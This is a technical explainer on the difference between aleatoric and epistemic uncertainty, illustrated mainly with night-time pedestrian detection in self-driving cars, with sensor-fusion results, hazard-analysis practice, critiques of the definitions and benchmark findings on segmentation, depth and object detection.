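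A lower speed limit changes the input the car decides from. The car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 9 metres from 30 km/h. The slower car can wait for an image taken at less than half the distance, in which the person is more than twice as tall and better lit by the headlights. The image from 21 metres is as uncertain as before, but the car no longer has to decide from it.

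### Measurements in darkness, fog and rain

Pedestrian detection from ordinary camera images is much worse at night. *Design and Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Dual-Spectrum Image Fusion Methods* (2025) measured it by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections. The score for these images fell from 0.674 by day to 0.518 at night. Nearly all the methods that merged ordinary and infrared images did significantly better than either kind alone.

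People can also identify more in a night-time scene when they have data from other sensors. For *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) recorded Swiss roads with an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Annotators first labelled each image from the picture alone, then revised the labels using lidar and event data, neighbouring frames, an enhanced version of the picture and a clear daytime recording of the same place. The revision raised the share of labelled pixels by 10.3%, to 78.5%, and the number of separate objects labelled by a factor of about 1.5. The gains were largest in fog and at night. Some of the extra information came from the ordinary camera, so the increase does not measure the contribution of the other sensors alone.

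Networks also gained. The table lists the panoptic quality of networks trained on the same 1,500 scenes with different sensors. Panoptic quality is a score out of 100 for how well a network outlines and names everything in a scene.

| Sensors | Day | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 49.4 | 39.4 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 |
| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 44.8 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 |
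| Camera and lidar | 53.7 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Camera, event camera, radar and lidar | 54.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 |

All four sensors together gained 10.3 points over the camera alone at night and 4.7 by day. Every row used the same number of scenes, so the added information outweighed the greater need for training data. The gain in fog was only 3.8 points. Fog scatters the lidar's laser light, and 22.3% of the labelled objects in fog returned no lidar points. Radar is generally less sensitive to such scattering, as *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes. These scores cover 19 classes, and pedestrians are only one of them.

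An extra sensor can also make a trained detector worse, even though it cannot make the ideal prediction worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two existing detectors that find cars with lidar and radar, and tested them on a Korean dataset with rain, sleet, fog and snow. The figures for one of them are average precision in per cent:

| State of the camera image | Lidar and radar | With camera | With camera and reliability map |
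|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Partly blocked | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.1 |
| Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

A fully blocked image shows no objects, so a detector does best to ignore it. The plain version with a camera had not learned to do so. The other detector lost even more on these images, falling from 38.8 to 25.4. The reliability map is a small extra network that estimates which parts of the image weather has spoiled and reduces their influence. It needed its own training signal, which came from labelling whole recordings as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. When Park and colleagues let the map learn only from detection errors, overall precision dropped from 78.6 to 76.4. With the extra signal and a correction for misaligned sensors, precision reached 82.0.

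Many evaluations of this kind use the same types of weather for training and testing, according to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*. A network that has learned to ignore a snow-covered lens may not ignore one covered in mud.

These scores are indirect evidence about aleatoric uncertainty, because they also depend on how well each network learned. Brödermann and colleagues also tested a camera-only network's confidence, using a score that does not penalize errors in difficult regions if the network marks them as uncertain. Difficult regions are those where the annotators' two rounds of labels disagreed or where no label was possible. The network's own confidence scored 44.3, compared with 46.9 for complete confidence everywhere and 75.2 for perfect marking. Its confidence was therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image were hard even for people.

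Hoarau and colleagues tracked how uncertainty changed as they added new kinds of data about insects and hospital patients. Their software outputs a set of classes that should contain the right one 95% of the time, and they counted a prediction as reliable if the set held a single class. With a photograph and the place of capture, 327 of 4,000 insects got a reliable prediction after 20,000 training examples. With DNA, 2,353 did after 1,000 examples. Across their experiments, new kinds of data reduced the number of predictions rejected for high aleatoric uncertainty, and more examples reduced the number rejected for high epistemic uncertainty. They classified each rejection by which estimate was larger, which assumes that the two are on the same scale. Wimmer and colleagues also argue that nobody can separate an aleatoric estimate from the model's own ignorance, so a drop in the aleatoric estimate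 may partly reflect better learning.

### When a sensor adds no information

A new sensor removes no uncertainty about whether a pedestrian is present if, given the image, its reading is equally likely with and without one. Clothing can cause this. Thermal cameras detect surface temperature, and according to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a detector can lose a person who wears heavy clothing or stands in front of something warm. The pedestrian's dark coat may therefore hide her from both the visible-light and thermal cameras.

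If one in five pedestrians wears a coat that makes them look as cold as an empty lane, the thermal camera shows a warm shape for 77% of pedestrians instead of 95%. When the image puts the odds at 50/50, a cold reading then leaves a 19% chance that someone is there, up from 5%. The average remaining uncertainty rises from 0.29 to 0.56 bits. The thermal camera does not help detect people in heavy coats, and a team that tested it only on lightly dressed people would miss this.

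Hot weather can also make detection less reliable. In *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025), a thermal system was more than 95% accurate in moderate temperatures, while ordinary cameras stayed below 60% at night. Above 32 °C, the thermal system's accuracy dropped to between 75% and 80%, and warm rocks beside the road caused most of its false alarms. The 95% figure also applied only to deer within 12 metres, which is too close for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop in time.

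A parked van blocks a thermal camera's view as well as an ordinary camera's. *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025) lists partly or fully hidden objects among the failures of a detector that uses both, along with distant objects whose heat matches the background. Hoarau and colleagues also found, in hospital data, that the benefit of an added source depends on what the model is predicting. Adding bacterial cultures raised the share of *E. coli* infections that the model recognised from 2% to 40%, but the share of high blood pressure cases it recognised went from 30% to 27%.

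### "Irreducible" in a HAZOP record

When a team lists "sensor noise, irreducible" as a cause, that label depends on the team's own design decisions, because it is true only for the sensors and operating design domain they chose. The record should name both and say what could reduce the uncertainty. For the row on the missed pedestrian, the cause could read: "With one visible-light camera, on urban streets up to 50 km/h including unlit ones, a dark coat may not stand out at 21 metres. A thermal camera, a lidar or a lower speed on unlit streets could remove part of this uncertainty."

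The team then has to give a reason for leaving the cause in place. Molloy and McDermid see a significant benefit in combining sensors that work at different wavelengths, but name money and computing capacity as drawbacks. Either can be a good reason if the team records a figure for it. When Park and colleagues added the camera to one of their detectors, it slowed from 9.75 to 6.95 images per second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 0.6 metres in the extra 41 milliseconds per image. A team can weigh that distance against the number of pedestrians the new sensor would find.

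The reason can also be a measurement, such as a test in which the thermal camera failed to show people in winter coats. For the parked van, the record can state that every sensor on the car needs a clear line of sight. If the city installs cameras at the crossing that send their detections to the car, that reason no longer holds and the team has to reopen the row.

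## Is the distinction well defined?

If a team can make irreducible uncertainty reducible by buying a thermal camera, the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may describe the team's choices more than the world. Critics have raised this doubt about the definitions, the formulas and the vocabulary, but most of their objections have reasonable replies.

### Labels that depend on the modeller

Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that even with a thrown die, the textbook case of randomness, someone who knew its starting position and every rotation could predict the number. Whether anyone can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen accept this, and they call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller expects to be able to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. Two engineers with different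 budgets can thus correctly give the same uncertainty different labels.

Li and colleagues distinguish the two more firmly. Their review treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure that more data does not change, and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. Their example is wind on a building, which varies by itself. Engineers estimate the wind's long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain and improves with more records. The distinction is harder to maintain for the strength of a steel beam. At the design stage, the strength varies at random from beam to beam. Once the beam is on site, an engineer can test it and reduce the uncertainty about its strength.

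The usual reply is that the labels are still useful within one model, because a team can use them to see where more data would help. In an example from Li and colleagues, a structure's resistance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions, the probability of failure is 0.27%. That figure is correct only if the engineer knows all four parameters exactly. If the average resistance could equally well be 45 or 55, the probability of failure is either 1.0% or 0.06%, and the average of the two is 0.54%, twice the original figure. Li and colleagues therefore want engineers to model the two kinds of uncertainty separately and to report the failure probability as a range or a distribution. An engineer who sees the range knows that further tests of the material could narrow it.

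Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen add another reason, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses either 1% or 9% of people on unlit streets, and the two rates are equally plausible. An analyst who treats the average of 5% as pure chance will put the probability of missing two people in a row at 0.25%. But the same unknown rate applies to both people, so the correct figure is the average of 0.01% and 0.81%, which is 0.41%. For three people in a row, the analyst's figure is too low by a factor of 2.9. Shared randomness has the same effect, since one bank of fog can hide everybody on the street, so the analyst also has to ask which events share a source of uncertainty.

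Some analysts hold that an ambiguous label is unimportant as long as it does not affect the insights that bear on a decision. In a report on safety margins for nuclear plants, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States examines whether a study's insights change when the analyst switches the label. In the example of two missed people they do, because the wrong label understates the risk by more than a third.

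### A contradiction between the definition and the measure

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the uncertainty that enough data would remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. Young, whose results on ensembles concerned how well disagreement tracks mutual information, also proves that this measure can conflict with the definition.

The proof uses a simpler version of the earlier example of a faint shape on unlit roads. The shape is either always a pedestrian or always a post, with equal probability, and the training images still come only from lit streets.

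Let J be the unknown fact about the shape and Y the correct label for an image of it on an unlit road. The total uncertainty about Y is log 2, or 1 bit. Someone who knew J would know Y, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part, the mutual information between J and Y, is 1 bit. A million more images of lit streets would leave the epistemic part unchanged, but one labelled image of the shape on an unlit road would reduce it to zero.

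This bit is epistemic if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the mutual information. If it is defined as whatever more training data would remove, the bit is not epistemic and must be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. No classification of uncertainty can satisfy both definitions.

The example does not depend on perfect labels. In the earlier version, where the shape breaks its rule 10% of the time, one label from an unlit road lowers the epistemic part from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, and ten labels lower it to less than 0.01. The example also does not depend on unlit roads being entirely absent from the training set. If one image in 10,000 comes from an unlit road, more of the same data eventually removes the uncertainty, so the definition holds again, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 7,800 images.

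Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without naming a way of collecting data, and replaces the two categories with three:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the current source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only if the data come from somewhere else.

The team cannot tell from a single epistemic estimate whether to collect more images or different ones. A fleet could record its usual lit routes for years without collecting images that help identify the shape.

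The natural defence is that most people who call epistemic uncertainty reducible mean reducible in principle by some data, such as one image from an unlit road, rather than by more of the same data. Similarly, Heiss and colleagues say that further samples from the same source cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty but that measuring additional features can. Young grants that the contradiction disappears if any data may count, but objects that people act on the narrow reading, in which only more data from the same source counts. They respond to images with high epistemic estimates by sampling more from the same source, and they trust an estimator because its output falls as the dataset grows, which is the check Kendall and Gal ran with their 400 depth images.

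That is a fair criticism of the practice, but it doesn't apply to a definition by source, which counts uncertainty as epistemic if it comes from not knowing the true relation between inputs and outputs. On that definition, the bit on the unlit road is epistemic regardless of what data anyone can get.

Young also shows that new information can create epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses three abstract bits, but a thermal camera could provide a real case. Some cameras show warm objects as white and others show them as black. Suppose a team gives even odds to each setting of its camera, and even odds that a pedestrian is present. A white patch then gives no information about the pedestrian, so the total uncertainty stays at 1 bit. Before the reading, the whole bit was aleatoric, because knowing the setting would not have helped. After the reading, knowing the setting would settle whether a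 pedestrian is present, so the whole bit is epistemic. The reading has not reduced the uncertainty, but the team can now remove it very easily by checking the setting.

### Two words for many quantities

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) blame much of the confusion on researchers having only two words for the many distinct quantities they want to discuss. The table lists the main meanings the paper identifies.

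| Word | Quantity | For the dark shape on the unlit street |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited training data | The doubt that would remain after endless images |
| Aleatoric | Spread in the training data or the test data | How often the labels for such shapes differ |
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the sampled networks | The estimate that the entropy formula gives today |
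| Epistemic | Fall in entropy that unlimited data would bring | How much doubt endless images would remove |
| Epistemic | Uncertainty about the weights | How many settings of the weights fit the images |
| Epistemic | Mutual information | How much the ten networks disagree today |

These quantities generally differ, though they can coincide in special cases. For example, many settings of the weights can give the same prediction, so a team can be very unsure of the weights but quite sure of the answer. Mutual information is only an estimate of the fall in entropy that unlimited data would bring. Bickford Smith and colleagues checked the estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation, trained on between 1 and 1,000 data points. They found that it could be far off, because a model with little data is bad at simulating the data it has yet to see. Mutual information was a better estimate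 of how much the next observation would reveal about the weights, which may explain why it works well for choosing which images to label next.

Their alternative starts from a decision. If p is the current belief about the answer z, and ℓ(a, z) is the cost of taking action a when the answer is z, then the uncertainty is the expected cost of the best available action:

h(p) = min_a E_p[ ℓ(a, z) ]

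If the action is to name one number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state a distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that distribution gave to the true answer, h is the entropy. Both standard measures therefore correspond to particular decision problems, neither of which involves braking.

Suppose braking for an empty lane has a loss of 1 and driving on towards a person has a loss of 100. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for braking and 100p for driving on, so the car should brake whenever p is above about 1%. The uncertainty h peaks at that threshold, at 0.99, although the entropy there is only 0.08 bits. At a probability of 50%, where entropy is highest, h is only 0.5 because braking is clearly the better choice.

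Reducible uncertainty is then the expected fall in h when new data arrive. It depends on the costs, on how the model learns and on the policy for collecting data, so the definition takes Young's point about sources into account. In the table, a type of shape has one of two equally likely pedestrian rates, and new images would show which rate is correct.

| Possible rates | Average | Mutual information | Expected cost now | Expected cost after the images | Reduction |
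|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or 70% | 50% | 0.12 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1% or 1.9% | 1% | 0.007 bits | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The networks' predictions differ far more for the shape whose rate is either 30% or 70%, but the car brakes at either rate, so the images would not change its decision. For the other shape, mutual information is close to zero, but the images would nearly halve the expected cost because the car could drive on if the rate turned out to be 0.1%.

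The weak point is the cost function. The factor of 100 is invented, and Bickford Smith and colleagues admit that the right costs can be hard to know. Using entropy does not avoid the problem, because entropy also corresponds to a cost function, and nobody chose that function for driving. They also concede that nobody can compute the full split into reducible and irreducible uncertainty, because it involves unlimited data, and recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of data instead.

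Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, build on this work but keep the two words. They report that opinion is divided, with Sale and colleagues (2026) defending the distinction and blaming its problems on the current mathematics. Their own view is that the measures follow from a choice of loss and need no separate justification. They draw answers from the model, score the true probabilities against those answers, and average the result over the sampled networks. This average, the expected subjective risk, splits into three parts:

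expected subjective risk = bias + epistemic + aleatoric

With the logarithmic loss, the last two terms are those of the entropy formula. Other losses give other published measures, so two measures can rank the same images differently without contradicting each other.

The bias term is the distance between the averaged prediction and the true rate, and it matters most for the person in the dark coat. When all ten networks output 0.01, the other two terms are close to zero, but if such images contain a person 90% of the time, the bias is 3.2 bits. A car cannot compute the bias on the road because it doesn't know the true rate, but a team can estimate it from labelled test images. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty and criticise methods based on second-order distributions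 for neglecting it.

On that usage, the middle term in Alamri and colleagues' equation is only part of epistemic uncertainty. The equation also holds for any set of networks, including ten that have all learned the same mistake, so calling the term "epistemic" does not establish that more data would reduce it.

### Frozen weights and ambiguous questions

The definitions are even harder to apply to language models. A developer trains the model once and freezes its weights before people use it. With only one setting of the weights, the mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero, so the entropy formula classifies all uncertainty as aleatoric, including uncertainty that looking up a word in a dictionary would remove.

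Questions can also be ambiguous. Suppose a user asks how many metres a car needs to stop but does not give the car's speed. If the model answers 21 half the time (right for 50 km/h) and 9 the other half (right for 30 km/h), the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. Further training cannot remove this uncertainty, but asking the user for the speed can.

Hou and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of uncertainty by generating possible clarifications of a question and calculating how much the entropy fell, on average, once the model had one. They called the result aleatoric because the uncertainty comes from the input. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that it makes no sense to call an uncertainty irreducible and then recommend asking the user to reduce it. They define epistemic uncertainty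 as whatever an experiment can reduce, and they count a clarifying question as an experiment:

I(Y; C | x) = H[ P(Y | x) ] − E_C[ H[ P(Y | x, C) ] ]

Here x is the question, Y the answer and C the clarification. If the model were given the speed and still gave the wrong distance one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so asking the user for the speed would remove 0.53 bits. C can also stand for other additions to the prompt, such as worked examples. Developers can also vary the weights to look for gaps in what the model learned.

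Hou and colleagues can reply that, for the question as the user typed it, the uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true relation between questions and answers, which is the standard meaning of aleatoric. A clarified question is a new input, just as a thermal image is for the car. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) likewise treats ambiguity as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. Both sides agree that the user could resolve the ambiguity, and disagree only about what to call the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues themselves say that the distinction depends on which experiments are available. Without a limit on those experiments, their usage makes even the uncertainty about a thrown die epistemic and leaves the aleatoric category empty.

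In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that the two categories are too limited for systems that converse with a user, and call for richer descriptions of uncertainty. In a companion article, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), they review popular definitions that directly contradict each other and propose a spectrum of uncertainties. The pedestrian detector has a milder form of the same difficulty. It can wait for the next image, taken a few metres closer, though it cannot question the person in the dark coat. Whether waiting makes the present uncertainty reducible depends on whether the car still has room to stop.

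### What a hazard analyst has to state

Most of these disputes come from something that one side left unstated. An analyst who writes "epistemic" in a hazard record can give the word a fixed meaning with four entries:

| Entry | For the night-time detector | What the word means without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One visible-light image, taken at least 21 metres from the person | Uncertainty that a thermal camera would remove could go under either label |
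| Model class | Ten networks with one architecture, trained on the same labels | Nobody can tell whether the word covers a mistake that all ten share |
| Decision and costs | Brake or drive on, with a missed person counted as 100 needless stops | A large disagreement that never changes the braking looks important |
| Data the team could collect | More images from the present routes, or images from unlit roads | "More data" could mean either source |

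The analyst can then replace "epistemic" with a testable claim, such as "Training on additional images from unlit roads would help this detector spot more people in dark coats in time to stop, but training on the same number of additional images from the present routes would not." The team can check this by retraining the detector separately with each set of images and comparing how many of these people each version misses.

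The four entries hold only within the list of classes that the developers wrote, so they do not cover ontological uncertainty.

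## What do the two estimates show in driving perception?

Driving software uses camera images and lidar scans to label each pixel with a class (segmentation), estimate distances (depth) and draw boxes around objects (detection). Tests only partly confirm what the definitions of the two uncertainties suggest. Aleatoric uncertainty should be high at the edges of objects and far from the car, where the sensor records little detail, and epistemic uncertainty should be high on things that were rare or missing in training. The exceptions include objects lying in the road.

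### Labelling each pixel

A segmentation network outputs class probabilities for every pixel. Engineers apply the entropy formula to each pixel, producing an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty map, each the size of the image.

Kendall and Gal drew such maps for CamVid, a set of 600 street images taken by day and at dusk, with 11 classes. In their examples, the aleatoric estimate was high along object outlines and for distant objects, and the epistemic estimate was high where the scene was hard to recognise. In one image the network failed to find the footpath, and only the epistemic estimate rose there. Modelling both kinds of uncertainty raised the mean intersection over union slightly, from 67.1 to 67.5. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

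Kendall and Gal's averages over whole test sets match the expected pattern less closely than their example maps do. Training the segmentation network on all the road images instead of a quarter of them reduced its average epistemic estimate by 31%, compared with 64% in the depth experiment. On photographs of rooms, the segmentation network's epistemic estimate was slightly higher after training on all the road images (0.0118) than after training on a quarter (0.0109), which makes sense because road images contain little information about rooms. The depth network's estimate for rooms fell from 15.0 to 4.87, although none of the added images came from the indoor collection. Kendall and Gal give no accuracy figures for the rooms, so their results don't show whether the depth network had become more accurate there or only more confident.

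In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) criticise that study for comparing average estimates between datasets instead of measuring how well an estimate picks out unfamiliar images. They tested five prediction methods, including dropout and an ensemble of five networks. Two others were test-time augmentation, which runs one network on several altered copies of the same image, and stochastic segmentation networks, which learn to output several plausible label maps for one image.

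Kahl and colleagues tested the measures on simulated shapes with blurred edges, lung scans that four people had each labelled, and street scenes. For the street scenes, networks trained on images from the computer game GTA V and then labelled real photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of European street images. They created ambiguity in the street data by swapping the labels of five classes, including person and road, with a probability of one third. They checked whether each measure was high where the labels disagreed, and whether it ranked images from a changed source above familiar ones.

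| Question | Expected | Simulated shapes | Lung scans | Streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do aleatoric measures follow disagreement between labels? | Yes | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Do epistemic measures follow it? | No | No | Often yes | No |
| Do epistemic measures detect images from a changed source? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do aleatoric measures detect them? | No | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

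The third row is the most encouraging for driving. Epistemic measures detected a change in the source of the images better than aleatoric and total uncertainty did on all the datasets, whereas in the ImageNet tests the aleatoric part usually detected corrupted images better. The epistemic advantage was largest when the familiar images were ambiguous, because total uncertainty is then high on familiar images too.

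The lung scan results contradict the usual view that only aleatoric measures capture uncertainty at edges. People mostly disagreed about where a nodule ends, and the epistemic measures often captured that disagreement. One likely reason is that separately trained networks also draw the outline in slightly different places.

It is doubtful whether the street result applies to real ambiguity. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* objects that a few hand-written rules could reproduce the swapped labels perfectly. Once a network recognises a pavement, it only has to assign a probability of two thirds to pavement and one third to the swapped class. This gives 0.92 bits of entropy on every pavement, however clear the picture. On the unlit street, by contrast, the aleatoric uncertainty comes from the picture itself.

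The same 2026 study tested 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images, each labelled by four or five specialists. The measure that theory recommends for a task usually did better than the alternative. A plain ensemble of five softmax networks performed best overall, which agrees with Kahl and colleagues' finding that ensembles were the most robust method. But in every combination that modelled epistemic uncertainty, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty, and multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it did not help. The images were small crops around one organ or tumour, so the ratio may differ in street scenes.

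Kahl and colleagues also tested how well the measures detect badly segmented images. Total uncertainty did better than average on familiar images. The epistemic measure was best on lung scans, and the aleatoric measure was best on street scenes, where the swapped labels covered large areas and caused many of the errors. An engineer who wants to rank errors therefore needs to know what causes most of them in their data.

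### From pixel values to one value

The software has to combine about 300,000 per-pixel estimates before the car can use them to decide whether to brake. Suppose the person in the dark coat covers 600 pixels of a 640 × 480 image, and the epistemic estimate is 0.5 bits on each of those pixels and 0.01 everywhere else. When she appears, the average over the whole image rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, which is too small a change to trigger an alarm. The highest average in any window of 10 × 10 pixels rises from 0.01 to 0.5. But because the window method uses the highest average anywhere in the image, a lamp post with an uncertain outline would trigger the same alarm even if the lane were empty.

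Kahl and colleagues compared three ways to combine pixel uncertainties into one score per image: the sum over the image, the score of the highest window, and the mean of all values above a threshold. When an image contained a single object, the sum mainly measured the object's size. On one of the lung tests, the choice of method affected the detection of unfamiliar images more than all the other choices did. No method was best on every dataset, so they recommend trying several, which takes little extra compute because the network doesn't have to run again.

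*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification* adds a method that divides an image's uncertainty by the length of the borders between predicted classes, since outlines are nearly always uncertain and larger objects have longer outlines. This worked best on the lung scans and made less difference on the other two datasets. In a street image, most borders belong to buildings, trees and parked cars. A team would do better to combine the uncertainty of only the pixels in the lane ahead, up to the car's stopping distance.

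Adding pixel entropies also overstates the uncertainty when the pixels' labels depend on each other. If the 600 pixels are either all pedestrian or all road, with even odds, each pixel has 1 bit of entropy and the sum is 600 bits, but their joint entropy is only 1 bit. Stochastic segmentation networks avoid this by learning which pixels' labels vary together. Kahl and colleagues found that these networks captured the swapped labels, which cover whole objects, while other methods put too much of the uncertainty at the borders.

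The epistemic estimate also depends on whether the software combines cells before or after comparing the networks. Many driving systems convert sensor data into a bird's-eye view, a map of the ground seen from above, and estimate for each cell whether something occupies it. Suppose five networks place a pedestrian 38 metres ahead and five place her at 42 metres. In each of those two cells, five networks output 0.99 and five output 0.01, so the epistemic estimate is 0.92 bits. The map appears to show two possible pedestrians, but all ten networks place one in the lane. The software can avoid this by first calculating, for each network, the probability that anything is in the lane, and then comparing the networks. The epistemic estimate for whether anything is in the lane, which decides whether to brake, is near zero, and the variance formula gives the disagreement about her distance.

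### Estimating distance

For distances, engineers apply the variance formula to each pixel. Kendall and Gal's results matched what is usually expected of the two estimates. The aleatoric estimate for depth was highest at long range and along object outlines, and the epistemic estimate was higher on people, who were rare in the training images.

Their outdoor depth images also show that distance can cause epistemic uncertainty. The distance labels came from a laser scanner and stop at 70 metres, so the network never learned what greater distances look like, and these regions dominated the epistemic map. Any team that takes its distance labels from a laser scanner can expect the same effect beyond the scanner's range. A longer-range scanner would help, although an engineer who held the usual view would attribute the uncertainty to the camera.

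The estimates may also have been too small. When the network was trained on all the training images, its average aleatoric and epistemic variances added up to about 3.3, while its root-mean-square error was 3.87 metres, a mean squared error of about 15. If the published variances are in square metres, the network underestimated its squared error by a factor of more than four. A network like this can still rank pixels well by their likely error, but a car that used its variances to set a safe distance would drive too close.

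To get one distance for a person, the software combines the estimates for her pixels. Suppose the average over 600 pixels is 25 metres and each pixel's estimate has a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.12 metres, and a car that needs 21 metres to stop would appear to have a safe margin. But neighbouring pixels share most of their features, so their errors are mostly shared. If the errors are entirely shared, the standard deviation of the average stays at 3 metres, and there is a 9% chance that she is closer than 21 metres. Kendall and Gal's loss treats each pixel separately, so the network's variances do not show which case applies.

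### Finding objects

A detector can be uncertain about what an object is and about where its box belongs. Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, estimated uncertainty for a lidar detector that finds vehicles in a bird's-eye view. They trained it on 9,918 scans from the KITTI driving dataset and tested it on 2,010 from other drives. For each candidate region, the network ran 40 times with half the units in three of its layers switched off. Mutual information over the 40 class scores measured the epistemic uncertainty about the class. Each box has eight corners with three coordinates each, and the sum of the variances of these 24 numbers over the 40 runs measured the epistemic uncertainty about position. An extra output layer predicted the aleatoric variance of the same 24 numbers in a single run. Feng and colleagues did not model aleatoric uncertainty about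 the class.

The results came close to the usual picture:

| Property of the detected vehicle | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate (position only) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between predicted and true box | Falls as the overlap grows | Little relation |
| Distance from the car | Almost no correlation (−0.03) | Rises with distance (0.54) |
| Corners hidden from the lidar | Not examined | Higher than for corners facing the lidar |
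| Vans, trucks and false detections | Often high for the class | Not examined |

The link with distance arises because the gaps between laser beams widen farther from the sensor, so a vehicle at 40 metres returns about a quarter as many points as one at 20 metres. Predicting the aleatoric variance also improved detection. With a required overlap of 0.5, the F1 score, which combines the share of vehicles found with the share of predicted boxes that are correct, rose from 0.634 to 0.651. Dropout lowered it to 0.625.

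The lack of a relation between aleatoric uncertainty and accuracy differs from Kendall and Gal's result, where either estimate alone ranked pixels by reliability almost equally well. False detections may explain part of the difference, since a box where there is no object can still be close to the car and have well-defined corners, which would give it low aleatoric uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues conclude that detections with low epistemic uncertainty are more likely to be accurate. But for classification, the entropy of the averaged score behaved much like mutual information, so separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty added little. The worst detections also had widely varying epistemic uncertainty, so a low value did not rule out a false detection.

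The evaluation covered only boxes with an average score above 0.5, which is a serious limitation for pedestrians. If five networks score a region 0.9 for "pedestrian" and five score it 0.05, the average is 0.475, so a detector with this threshold discards the region along with its epistemic estimate of 0.62 bits. Feng and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on motorways could use epistemic uncertainty to find unfamiliar city objects, such as pedestrians and cyclists, for further training. This would work only for objects that get a box. To keep the others, the developers would have to store uncertain regions before applying the threshold, or use a segmentation network, which assigns an estimate to every pixel whether or not it finds an object.

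### Objects that no class covers

Segmentation networks can also assign a known class to an unknown object. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on Cityscapes that labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence. That mistake would make a car brake, but labelling the animal as road would mark the lane as free for the planner. Kendall and Gal mention a similar error in a real crash in May 2016, when a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They think a high uncertainty estimate might have helped the system avoid the crash, but they did not test whether their method would have produced one.

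Blum and colleagues measured how well different scores mark the pixels of unexpected objects. One test set consists of real photographs of small hazards on roads and car parks. They left out recordings in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes already includes children and bicycles. Another has animals, furniture and other objects pasted into street images. The table gives the average precision in per cent and, in brackets, the share of ordinary pixels that a score flags when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the object pixels.

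| Score | Real hazards | Pasted objects | Accuracy of the ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.3 (95.0%) | 2.5 (95.0%) | 80.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 1.8 (44.8%) | 12.9 (39.8%) | 80.3 |
| Mutual information, from dropout | 9.8 (38.5%) | 48.7 (15.5%) | 73.8 |
| Density of features, lowest over several layers | 4.3 (47.2%) | 62.1 (17.4%) | 80.3 |
| Extra class, trained on pixels outside the known classes | 10.3 (22.1%) | 45.0 (19.4%) | 70.4 |

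Mutual information did better than softmax confidence on both sets, as the usual picture predicts, and needed no examples of unexpected objects in training. On the real hazards it was still far from usable as an alarm. At the threshold used for the bracketed figure, it wrongly flagged 38.5% of ordinary pixels. Object pixels make up only about 0.3% of those images, so fewer than one flagged pixel in a hundred belonged to an object. The alarm also missed one object pixel in twenty, because the epistemic estimate there was lower than on any of the wrongly flagged pixels.

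The benchmark scores only the network's uncertainty, not the label it chose, so it doesn't show how many of the objects the network classified as road. A grey box on grey asphalt can lead every sampled network to the same confident answer, as with the missed person in the dark coat.

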